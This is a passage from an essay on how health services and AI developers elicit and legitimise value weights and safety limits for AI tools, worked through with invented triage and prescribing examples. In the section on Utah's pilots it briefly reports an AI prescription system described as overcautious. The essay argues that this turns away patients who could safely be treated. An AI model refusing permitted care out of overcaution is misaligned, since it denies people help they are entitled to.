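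The Borda rule needs no common scale, so nobody can gain influence by using more extreme numbers. But the result can depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose three voters rank pantry A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C closes, A beats B by three votes to two, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. The late bid for the triage software raised the same problem, but here it arises without explicit ranges.

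Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and on average they gave the most weight to the charity's employees. This is an advantage over having a committee set the weights alone, though it leaves open who chose the participants. The recipients' representatives were mostly organisations, so the families who ate the food had less direct influence than the people who handed it out.

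The votes formed the allocation rule itself, a more direct influence than most patient preference studies have. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people are more likely to trust an AI tool if they understand how and why it uses certain data. Greater trust does not show that more food reached the people who needed it most. *The Right to AI* also warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can tire participants. A charity can avoid this more easily than a survey company because the charity controls the decision.

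Governments have found it harder to apply elicitation to tools used to investigate or punish people. In 2021, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied software that predicts child maltreatment. Participants explored the data and predictions on a screen while an interviewer asked what they considered fair. The interviews revealed the principles behind their judgements, but the project tested the method and did not set the weights of a working tool.

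Turning a view about fairness into a weight requires a choice between definitions that can conflict. Suppose a tool flags families for investigation, and in two communities half the flags are correct and the tool finds 60 per cent of the families where a child is at risk. If b is the share of families where a child is at risk, v the share of flags that are correct and s the share of at-risk families found, then

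false positive rate = [b/(1 − b)] · [(1 − v)/v] · s

In a community where 20 per cent of families have a child at risk, the tool wrongly flags 15 per cent of the families who don't. In a community where 10 per cent do, it wrongly flags 6.7 per cent. A flag is equally reliable in both communities, but an innocent family in the first is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. Parents and social workers could say how much of one kind of equality, in reliability or in wrong flags, they would give up for the other.

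The answer would still depend on probabilities nobody knows well. Records include only maltreatment that someone reported and an agency confirmed. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily, the recorded figures of 20 and 10 per cent may partly reflect that difference in reporting. Justice tools have a similar problem because courts cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released. The English citizens' juries worried about bias in such data, but they had no power over a court's software.

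Some researchers now ask stakeholders to examine the whole system before anyone weights its criteria. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes an exercise in which municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations mapped Avola, software that a municipality uses to put its policies into practice. Mapping can reveal an affected group or a missing means of appeal that a list of criteria would omit. But ombudsmen and civil society organisations speak for residents as experts, so their views don't show which trade-offs residents themselves would accept.

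### General-purpose AI

A model that writes code, answers medical questions and discusses politics has no single affected population. Developers have nevertheless asked the public how such models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular rules into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own constitution and performed about as well on other tests.

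This research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The votes did not produce value weights, because participants could support both a rule favouring helpfulness and a rule against harm without saying what should happen when the two conflict. The sample included only people in the United States, although people elsewhere use the same models.

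OpenAI's 2025 exercise came closer to a choice experiment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative answers to the same prompts, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. Ranking complete answers makes people trade one quality against another, such as caution against frankness. But respondents cannot tell from the answers alone how likely a frank one is to help somebody commit a crime, because that depends on who else asks and what they do next.

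In both exercises the company had the authority to act on the results, unlike the organisers of many public surveys. It was also free to ignore the results. NICE can ignore a survey too, but it works under public law and has to justify its methods to people outside the organisation.

Another approach is to ask people what should be done about a harm, and by whom. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) gave laypeople short stories about how generative AI might damage the news media, and compiled their suggestions into a list of 228 measures. Other laypeople rated how much they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it should be. This approach suits harms of unknown probability, because people can say that schools should teach careful use of AI without estimating how much harm that would prevent.

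But the researchers had already chosen which harms the public would consider. They scored possible harms on severity (weighted 0.4) and on plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups (0.2 each). An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten, including clickbait and changing job roles, with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. The laypeople's priorities are informative about the harms on this list, but they can't show whether the public would have chosen the same ten.

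### Who weights the groups?

The most elaborate proposal for general-purpose AI, *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025), would score the severity of threats that language models pose to democracy. It would combine risk weights from seven groups: democratic institutions, civil society, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. In the simplest version, a group weights four criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. If the total is above 0.6, a committee could require changes to the model, and if it is above 0.8, the committee could suspend the model.

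The table shows an invented case in which a chatbot gives voters false information about an election.

| Criterion | Score | Affected communities' weight | Industry's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on democracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ease of exploitation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ease of replication | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of people exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Severity** | | **0.67** | **0.46** |

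The committee could act with the communities' weights but not with industry's. If it averaged the two, it could act only if the communities had more than two-thirds of the say. Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose to set each group's share by formula:

u = α·log p + β·expertise + γ·impact

share of group k = e^(u_k) / Σⱼ e^(u_j)

Here p measures how well a severity model fitted to past incidents agrees with the group's view. The multiplier α is 1 for everyone, β ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and γ ranges from 0.8 to 2.0, with the highest value for affected communities. Sahoo and Chhawacharia chose these numbers themselves, so two researchers would largely decide how much influence each of the seven groups has.

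They also give no scale for expertise and impact, and the choice of scale can greatly change each group's share because the formula is exponential. Suppose affected communities score 0.2 for expertise and 1 for impact, with multipliers of 0.5 and 2. Technical experts score 1 and 0.2, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8. The other five groups score 0.5 on both, with multipliers of 1, and p is equal for everyone. The table shows the shares with these scores and with the same judgements recorded on a scale from 0 to 10.

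| Group | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected communities | 30.2% | 98.8% |
| Technical experts | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| Each of the other five groups | 10.1% | under 0.01% |

The term for p creates a different problem. With α at 1, a group's share is proportional to p, so a group whose view agrees a tenth as well with the fitted model gets a tenth of the share, other things being equal. Some groups had more influence than others over the records of past incidents. Communities whose complaints nobody recorded would probably disagree with the model and so lose influence.

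It is also unclear how the groups' weights would affect the final score. The advanced version calculates severity with coefficients fitted to past incidents, and its formulas don't use these weights. An analyst could add them by averaging them according to each group's share, but would then have to decide how far the public's values may override the fitted model.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia make a reasonable case for trying. Existing risk scores contain unstated political choices, and a published formula at least lets critics find and contest them. They plan to test the score on past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, but have not yet done so. Such a test could show whether the score would have triggered action, but not whether the groups had the right shares, because past cases provide no correct shares for comparison.

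If the groups disagree irreconcilably, the proposal requires discussion and a check of how other weights would change the score, then adopts the most protective assessment from directly affected communities. This rule makes sense because those communities bear the harm, but it sets the weighted average aside in the most contentious cases and gives great power to whoever speaks for the communities. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear way to identify those representatives. When millions of people use a model for different purposes, several groups could claim to be the most affected and demand opposite things.

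## Which safety criteria should not be traded off?

A weighted average allows compensation, meaning that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Few people object when a lower price makes up for a slightly longer wait, but many would object if it made up for serious injuries. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would limit compensation by not using a weighted average for the most contentious threats, and Germany's rules for driverless cars limit it by forbidding any weighing of victims by personal features.

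Suppose a health service wants software that issues prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It scores four tools on fixed linear scales for severe harms (from 50 per 100,000 prescriptions to none, weighted 0.50), cost (from £20 per prescription to nothing, weighted 0.30) and waiting time (from 24 hours to none, weighted 0.20). All the figures are invented.

| Tool | Severe harms per 100,000 | Cost per prescription | Wait | Total |
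|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | £2 | none | 67.0 |
| B | 8 | £11 | 12 hours | 65.5 |
| C | 4 | £12 | 18 hours | 63.0 |
| D | 3 | £19 | 24 hours | 48.5 |

Tool A scores higher than B, although it severely harms 22 more people per 100,000 prescriptions. It loses 22 points for those harms but gains 13.5 for its price and 10 for its speed. Under these weights, one severe harm per 100,000 prescriptions is equivalent to a saving of 67 pence per prescription, or about £67,000 in total.

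The service could try to exclude A by giving harm a higher weight. If that weight is w, a tool with perfect scores on everything else can make up for as many as 50(1 − w)/w extra harms, so w must be above 0.69 to ensure that no tool can make up for 22. At 0.70, with the other two weights in their old proportion, A drops to last place, but C also overtakes B, by 74.6 to 72.9. The new weight therefore changes the choice between B and C, even though the service may have considered both safe enough.

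### Laws and rights

The clearest reason to exclude something from the trade-off is that the law forbids it. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including software that infers employees' emotions at work. If a vendor's triage tool analyses nurses' faces to rate their motivation, that feature is unlawful no matter how much the tool reduces missed emergencies. The hospital should reject the feature before asking anyone for weights.

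Many legal rules still require weighing one thing against another. The ban on inferring emotions has an exception for medical or safety reasons. In Britain, a hospital generally can't justify treating a patient worse because of her race, but it may be able to justify a practice that applies to everyone but disadvantages one ethnic group. It has to show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and courts judge proportionality partly by weighing the benefit against the disadvantage.

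Lawful tools can still differ in fairness, so a hospital that rejects every discriminatory tool should keep reliability across groups as a criterion for comparing the rest.

### Harms without a known probability

Suppose a faulty update could make the prescribing software severely harm 2,000 patients in one night. The expected number of victims is 0.02 a year if the annual chance of this is 1 in 100,000, and 20 a year if it is 1 in 100. For a service that issues 100,000 prescriptions a year, tool B's total would fall by the same number of points. Better elicitation can't narrow that gap, and experience narrows it only slowly. Even ten years without such a failure would be consistent with an annual chance of about 26 per cent.

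Some people would apply the precautionary principle here. The philosopher Stefánsson notes that nobody agrees on its exact wording. He quotes an influential version from the Rio Declaration, which says that states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires a trade-off. A stricter version that forbade anything with an unknown chance of catastrophe would rule out all four tools and probably much of the software that hospitals already use.

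A maximum probability of failure would not help either, since nobody could check whether a tool met it. The service can instead limit how much damage a failure could do. If every update goes to only 100 patients in its first week, a fault that shows up within that week harms at most 100 people, however likely it was. The service can also keep the most dangerous drugs off the software's list. These limits sacrifice some speed and convenience, but they don't require the service to invent a probability.

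### People who refuse to trade

Some people won't trade a safety criterion for anything a survey offers, so they always choose the option that is better on that criterion. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A* calls this a dominant preference. In *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn’s disease*, a discrete choice experiment with 13 questions, 15 patients (9.6 per cent) did this. Seven always avoided the steroid prednisone, and five always avoided a rare risk of cancer.

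These five may still accept a higher cancer risk in return for enough of something else. Someone who picks the option with the lowest cancer risk 90 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of picking it 13 times in a row. The survey may also have offered too little in return, since a respondent who refuses every trade has shown only that she would need more than the researchers offered.

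Other respondents may be simplifying the task. *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment* cites research in which people reduced risks of 10, 30 and 50 per cent to low, medium and high. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, found that 34 of 201 respondents failed at least one check on the quality of their answers. When asked about their choices, about 40 per cent of those who failed gave reasons other than ignoring criteria or simplifying the task.

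Excluding everyone with a dominant preference will therefore remove some people who sincerely refuse to make trade-offs, while keeping everyone will treat some careless answers as principled. *Self-stigmatization and treatment preferences*, a study of depression medicines, kept such respondents because the pattern could be a valid preference. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, by Johnson, Yang and Reed, found that studies rarely report such validity checks, so readers often can't tell how much this decision matters.

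Refusal is even more common in time trade-offs. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, cites an average of 57 per cent of respondents refusing to give up any time to avoid poor health. The review argues against excluding them, because some people place a near-infinite value on life. But a respondent might also refuse because the condition described seems too mild to justify giving up even a few weeks of life.

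Psychologists use the terms "protected" or "sacred" for values that people refuse to trade. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money to disavow their values. The values that people refused to sell were associated with more activity in brain regions linked to retrieving rules. This fits the idea that people with such values follow a rule without working out a price. However, brain activity is only indirect evidence of how people reason, and those who turned down the sums offered might have accepted larger ones.

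Whether people accept a trade also depends on what they get in return. According to *Omission and Compromise*, people especially resist exchanging goods such as life and health for things that can be bought or sold. A patient who rejects one extra death in return for £1 million may answer differently if the £1 million would pay for nurses who prevent three deaths. A health service should ask people who refuse the first trade about the second. If most of them still refuse, it has a good reason to set a limit. If only a tenth do, a limit would impose their rule on everyone who would accept the trade.

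### Criteria that overlap

A criterion may also not belong in the weighted sum because other criteria already capture its effects. Suppose the health service adds the share of prescriptions that a doctor checks, with a weight of 0.20, and reduces the other weights in proportion. Doctors check none of tool A's prescriptions, 10 per cent of B's, and all of C's and D's. C now scores highest with 70.4 points, against 58.8 for D, 54.4 for B and 53.6 for A. But C's low rate of harm already reflects the mistakes its doctors catch, so the service has counted the same benefit twice.

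Choosing criteria that don't overlap is hard in practice. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, a review of the method's problems, lists 20 studies that reported difficulty selecting and defining criteria. The service can drop the doctor's check as a criterion, or redefine it to cover only what patients value besides fewer errors, such as having someone to question. Double counting justifies changing the list of criteria but doesn't justify exempting human oversight from trade-offs.

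### Limits, vetoes and priorities

Analysts can restrict compensation in several ways. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* divides multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) into value measurement (such as the weighted sum), reference-level models and outranking models. The table shows four alternatives applied to the prescribing tools, where h is the number of severe harms per 100,000 prescriptions.

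| Rule | Definition in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | highest total wins | A |
| Minimum threshold | reject any tool with h above 10 | B, C or D |
| Veto | no tool may rank above another that has at least 15 fewer harms | B, if totals decide the rest |
| Strict priority | lowest h wins; other criteria only break ties | D |
| Two-stage rule | reject any tool with h above 10, then highest total wins | B |

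With a minimum threshold, the service rejects any tool that falls below a fixed level of safety. This excludes A but doesn't show which of the others to buy. Using several thresholds can exclude every tool. If the service also required a wait of no more than eight hours, no tool would pass, and the service would have to decide which limit to relax.

A veto in an outranking model depends on the other tools. A can't rank above B because it causes 22 more harms. If the only rival caused 20, A would be within the permitted difference and could win, despite being three times over the fixed limit. A veto is therefore useful for stopping a much worse tool from beating a better one, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner is safe. (Some organisations also use the word for a person's right to reject an option, which works quite differently.)

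Under strict priority, also called lexical priority, the service would choose D over C to avoid one severe harm per 100,000 prescriptions, even though D costs £700,000 more and makes each patient wait six hours longer. If each rate comes from a trial of 100,000 prescriptions, the difference between three harms and four could easily be due to chance, so the extra spending may not reduce harm at all.

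The deeper problem with strict priority is how it handles risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such rules are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the service gives priority only to avoiding certain harms, the rule never applies, because no prescription is certain to harm anyone. If it gives priority to avoiding any chance of harm, it can't prescribe at all. It could ignore chances of up to 1 in 10,000, but 100,000 prescriptions with exactly that chance would harm about ten people, so the programme as a whole may be unacceptable even though each prescription is acceptable.

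The same difficulty affects thresholds, so a limit must be defined per prescription, per patient or per year of use. The two-stage rule avoids the excessive sacrifices that strict priority requires, because harm below the limit can again be traded against other criteria. Harm should stay in the second-stage sum, since B's eight harms are still worse than C's four. This does not count harm twice, because a tool earns no points for passing the first stage.

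The analyst must also keep the original scale or adjust the weights. If she stretches the harm scale to run from 10 to 0 and leaves its weight at 0.50, C outscores B by 47.0 to 33.5.

### Utah's acne pilot

A prescribing pilot in Utah relies on limits of this kind. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review. The system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These limits exclude oral medicines, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

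ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 100 | two physicians approve each prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | up to 500 | one physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | – | 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | – |

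ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Neither high agreement nor the low price can make up for a serious adverse event.

The numerical targets offer less protection than they seem to. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the limit in the invented example. Most of the protection against severe harm must therefore come from restricting the drugs and the patients. The agreement target also counts a physician's preference for a slightly different cream the same as a judgement that the treatment is dangerous. The company reports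 more than 96 per cent agreement in earlier cases. If the true figure is exactly 96 per cent and each of the first 100 patients counts once, the system would have about a one-in-five chance of missing the target.

Other limits are legal. The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from selling users' data or disclaiming liability for physical harm from the system's outputs. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

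The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents to date in an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. Testers who attacked the system did find potential vulnerabilities. Slides from the State of Utah describe the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". Calling overcaution good is also a value judgement, because an overcautious system sends away some patients who could safely have had their medicine.

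### Does a limit only hide the weight?

Critics of limits reply that every limit implies a trade-off for options near it. Suppose a fifth prescribing tool, E, is free and instant but causes 11 severe harms per 100,000 prescriptions. It would score 89 on the weighted sum. The two-stage rule excludes it, so the service buys B for an extra £1.1 million per 100,000 prescriptions. B causes three fewer harms, so the service pays about £367,000 to avoid each one and also accepts a longer wait. Among the tools that pass, the weights imply a value of £67,000 for avoiding the same harm.

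A limit that ignores existing care can also harm patients. If doctors now cause 14 severe harms per 100,000 prescriptions and E is the only tool on offer, a limit of 10 rules out E and keeps the more harmful care in place. Somebody also chose 10 over 5 or 20, presumably because a stricter limit would have cost too much or excluded too many tools. A limit on ordinary, measurable harm therefore involves a trade-off, as a weight does, and the service should have to defend it in the same way.

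The reply is weaker against a legal ban. Legislators may have traded benefits against harms when they wrote the law, but a hospital has no authority to redo that trade-off with its own weights. The reply is also weaker when nobody knows how likely harm is. Utah's cap of 100 patients in the first stage implies some judgement about delay and risk, but nobody can calculate how much delay it imposes per harm avoided without assuming a probability of harm.

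Limits also protect against mistakes in the weights, even if the limits themselves rest on a trade-off. Two elicitation methods can give very different weights for the same patients, so a health service can't be confident that its own weight of 0.50 is accurate. Without a limit, an error in that weight could lead it to buy tool A, with 30 severe harms per 100,000 prescriptions. With a limit of 10, the worst outcome of a wrong weight would be buying B instead of D, a difference of five harms.

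The critics are right that this protection means giving up some benefits. When the service announces a limit, it can also name the best tool that narrowly failed and publish how much money and waiting time that tool would have saved. Patients could then see that rejecting E costs £1.1 million, and argue for a limit of 11.

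## What would make a set of weights legitimate?

When a health service publishes the downsides of a safety limit, patients can argue for a different limit. Somebody then has to decide whether they are right, and patients may ask what entitles that person to decide. More accurate weights don't answer that question. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends statistically sound care but leaves the patient unable to understand or contest the trade-off behind it.

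A decision can be legitimate without being right. In *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, Nyrup (2021) points out that people can accept a verdict of not guilty after a fair trial even if they think the defendant did it. Conversely, a dictator who sends food to famine victims does the right thing but has no legitimate authority.

### Four accounts of authority

The leading account in health care is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed for decisions about rationing. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) sets four conditions. A hospital that followed them would publish its triage weights and its reasons for them, rely on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant, and revise the weights in light of new evidence or arguments. The fourth condition is that someone enforces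 the other three. But people can agree that nurses' workload is relevant and still disagree about how much it should count.

The conditions suit a decision of this size. *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* used them to judge how one hospital took up a new technology. But seven doctors could meet all four conditions without surveying any patients. Rid argues in *Justice and procedure* (2009) that Daniels leaves it unclear in what sense the process makes its outcomes fair, and that the conditions need amending.

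Under democratic authorisation, the power to set weights has to come from voters, usually through a law and through officials whom an elected government can remove. The board of a public hospital may have this power, but a vendor that sets a default alarm threshold does not. A representative survey doesn't confer it either, because respondents hold no office and can't be voted out. This account's weakness is that a majority can overlook a minority's good reasons. Nyrup recalls that gay activists in the 1980s resisted reporting HIV infections by name, because privacy breaches and discrimination were more likely than with other diseases.

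Public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, requires people with power to justify how they use it with reasons that others can accept whatever their religion or outlook on life. Rawls had constitutional questions in mind, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes proposals to govern AI in a similar way. Some of these proposals would use norms that diverse stakeholders would endorse instead of adding up their preferences.

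A survey average can't meet this standard alone. Suppose patients give little weight to extra errors affecting people who speak little of the local language, because they think those people shouldn't be in the country. The survey may measure this weight accurately, but the hospital could not justify it to the patients who suffer the errors. A choice experiment doesn't record reasons, so the hospital would have to ask for them separately. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas went further and wanted actual discussion with the people affected. Simulated discussions between language models can't yet replace that.

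The strictest account of legitimacy requires the consent of everyone exposed to the risk. Nyrup argues that consent can settle a trade-off only when the trade-off is between one patient's own values. Triage software sorts a single queue, so a patient who refuses it may still wait behind people it has ranked. If every patient had a veto, one person could prevent all the others from having a better tool.

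These accounts conflict when a minority has a good reason to object. Suppose the triage software would catch one more emergency per 1,000 patients if it also read social services records. Nine in ten surveyed patients and the regional government approve. Some families object because they fear staff would see old child protection inquiries and treat them worse. Democratic authorisation would let the hospital go ahead. Consent would require it to leave out the objectors' records, which might make the software less accurate for them. Under public reason and accountability for reasonableness, the hospital would have to answer the objection, for example by hiding the records from staff. It could then proceed even if some families still objected.

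Bambauer and Zarsky, who write about fairness in AI, would ask for less. They argue that where the law sets no clear priority, an algorithm that makes well-considered trade-offs should count as "fair enough". This is a sensible minimum for developers, but it gives patients no way to challenge the result. A hospital with a shared queue can't get everyone's consent, but it can give the decision to a board with legal authority, publish the reasons and provide a right of appeal. It can also let people withhold data when this harms nobody else.

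### Should the numbers or the discussion decide?

*Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Legitimate Health Benefit Package Design* (Baltussen, Jansen and Oortwijn, 2021) turns accountability for reasonableness into a working procedure for HTA agencies. Stakeholders discuss the evidence at each stage, from choosing the criteria to making a recommendation. The agency publishes its arguments and hears appeals. Daniels recommended consulting the people affected, while this procedure ideally gives them seats on the committee. In Pakistan, more than 100 disease experts and stakeholders joined committees to design a package of publicly covered care. Technical groups sorted treatments into high, medium and low priority by discussion and majority vote, and a rapporteur recorded their arguments and votes.

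Weights have at most a supporting role in this approach. Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues, who want agencies to always deliberate, cite a South Korean study in which clinical benefit had a weight of 22 per cent. A cancer drug with no clinical benefit could therefore score up to 78 out of 100 if it did well on everything else. Any committee would notice this mistake, and its discussion can also bring in facts about a particular product that no general list of criteria includes.

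Some agencies use a few numerical rules instead of a full set of weights. In the Netherlands, the National Health Care Institute initially recommends a treatment for a mild condition only if it costs less than €20,000 per QALY. The limit is €50,000 for severe conditions and €80,000 for very severe ones. A committee then discusses whether anything else should change the recommendation.

The case for explicit weights is that outsiders can inspect them. *Predictably unequal*, an article on health disparities and clinical prediction, argues that replacing an algorithm with a human decision-maker only hides a conflict between values, whereas a formal model opens it to scrutiny. Suppose a committee without explicit weights buys one hospital the tool that misses fewer emergencies and another hospital the tool that raises fewer false alarms, citing patient safety both times. Outsiders can't tell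 whether it applied different values or had different facts. If the committee had published that it would accept up to 72 false alarms to avoid one missed emergency, a patient group could check both decisions against that rate and argue for a different one.

Baltussen and colleagues accept that weights make decisions more consistent and transparent. But the hospital has to publish its scales and data as well as its weights, because in the American lung score a new rating scale did more than the new weight to favour nearby patients. The hospital can then follow the weighted ranking unless the committee gives written reasons for departing from it. This keeps the ranking open to inspection and still lets the committee reject a useless drug.

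### Does discussion change people's minds?

Baltussen, Jansen and Oortwijn say there is good evidence that people learn from deliberation and can change their opinions when they hear contrary information. In MCDA, however, Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues found that only 10 of 35 studies with weighted scores reported any deliberation, and that it changed the ranking in just three. Where the ranking did not change, members may have agreed with the scores or deferred to them.

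A project in Kazakhstan suggests that deference is a real danger. *The Use of Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design* (Oortwijn, Surgey and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped a 15-member committee rank 25 health technologies. Twelve members divided 100 points among four criteria, without being told what ranges the criteria covered. On average, they gave 33.75 points to effectiveness, 25.42 each to safety and the strength of the evidence on effectiveness, and 15.42 to severity of disease. The researchers ranked 13 technologies with these weights and the other 12 with rules based on cost-effectiveness and severity.

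The committee changed neither ranking. The weights left out cost, so members were supposed to consider it in their discussion, but Oortwijn and colleagues could not tell whether they did so adequately. The committee preferred the weights because they produced a clear ranking. Oortwijn and colleagues warn that participants tend to treat such scores as final. The meetings took place online during the pandemic, which probably made participation harder.

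The opposite danger is that one powerful person dominates the committee. Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues think weights reduce this danger, but they don't measure how often it happens. The Kazakh committee's chair was the vice-minister of health, which may have discouraged dissent. Oortwijn and colleagues suggest that members write down their arguments before sharing them and voting. Organisers could also hold a private vote before the discussion. If members then regularly move towards the chair's first vote, whatever the evidence, the chair is probably dominating the discussion.

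### What does the law require?

Recent American and European rules encourage consultation but don't let the people consulted decide. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memo to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Agencies that use AI for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety must let users and the public submit feedback "where appropriate". They must use this feedback to inform their decisions, but an agency could still comply if it read the comments and changed nothing.

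The memo also requires agencies to offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. A veteran could use this to contest her own triage result, but the memo gives her no right to change the weights behind it. Agencies can waive these requirements if meeting them would seriously impede critical operations, and limited pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

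The European Union's AI Act treats emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. As the Act was first adopted, the assessment had to describe the groups likely to be affected and the risks to them (European Commission's *Article 27*), but it did not have to include those groups' views. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of those groups, but a recital helps to interpret a law and creates no duty.

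Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that amendments in force since July 2026 give deployers more leeway in these assessments and postpone the duties for uses such as triage to December 2027. Campaigners had wanted stronger rules. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, called stakeholder engagement essential, and the Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) wanted affected groups to be able to halt a deployment.

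Employment law can give staff more power over technology than patients have. In Germany, a private employer generally needs its works council's agreement, or an arbitration ruling, to introduce technology that can monitor employees. Nurses might therefore be able to block software because it records how fast they answer alarms, but patients could not block the same software because it misses emergencies.

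Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law leaves public authorities free to assess more than the Act requires, or to decide against using AI. A public hospital could therefore promise in advance to let patients' answers influence its decision.

### A protocol for the triage software

The hospital's board should make that promise in a public resolution before anyone answers a questionnaire. It could commit to buying the tool that ranks first under the elicited weights, unless two-thirds of a committee vote to depart from the ranking and publish their reasons. Baltussen, Jansen and Oortwijn suggest letting people who represent general interests vote, and letting those concerned with a particular technology speak but not vote. Patients, residents and staff would therefore vote, while the vendors could only speak.

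Next, the hospital should set fixed limits and ranges before it opens the bids. Suppose nurses without software now miss 12 emergencies per 1,000 patients. The hospital rejects any tool that misses more and runs the scale from 12 to 2, the best result it thinks achievable. A late bid then cannot change the order of the other tools. At this stage, the hospital should also rule out unlawful features and invite the public to propose criteria managers have forgotten.

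The hospital could then survey 300 patients and residents about missed emergencies, false alarms and reasons that a nurse can check, and ask staff how many alarms they can handle. It should recruit another 100 patients who speak little of the local language and analyse their answers separately. A discrete choice experiment would show which trade-offs people make, and a second method would show how much the weights depend on the method used. Interviews with 20 or 30 respondents could reveal the reasons behind the weights, including any reasons that the hospital could not defend in public.

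The committee members should vote privately, discuss the results, and vote again. The hospital should publish both votes, each group's weights, the ranking each set of weights produces, and the arguments of members who disagreed. Patients can then see whether their group would have chosen another tool.

### Would other weights change the choice?

A robustness analysis tests whether the decision stays the same under other plausible weights. The table applies six sets of weights to tools A and B from the original triage example. Tool C is the compromise between them. It misses 5 emergencies and raises 205 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and it gives reasons that a nurse can check for 56 per cent of alerts. All the numbers are invented.

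| Source of weights | Missed emergencies, false alarms, reasons | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 63.0 | 60.5 | **67.3** |
| Nurse's swing weights | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 61.4 | 61.4 | **67.1** |
| Second panel | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 59.0 | 63.0 | **66.5** |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 53.3 | **66.7** | 65.0 |
| Patients most worried about missed emergencies | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | **72.0** | 55.0 | 68.5 |
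| Patients most worried about long waits | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 44.0 | **72.0** | 65.0 |

If the choice is only between A and B, the two panels disagree and the nurse's weights produce a tie. C wins with all three of these sets of weights. It loses with the other three by at most 7 points, whereas A trails by up to 28 and B by up to 17.

Six sets could still miss a plausible combination that changes the winner, so the analyst should also check everything in between. Suppose the survey's margins of error and the second method together put the weight on missed emergencies (w₁) between 0.45 and 0.65 and the weight on false alarms (w₂) between 0.20 and 0.35. Reasons get the rest. A's lead over B is then

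A − B = 50w₁ − 30w₂ − 20

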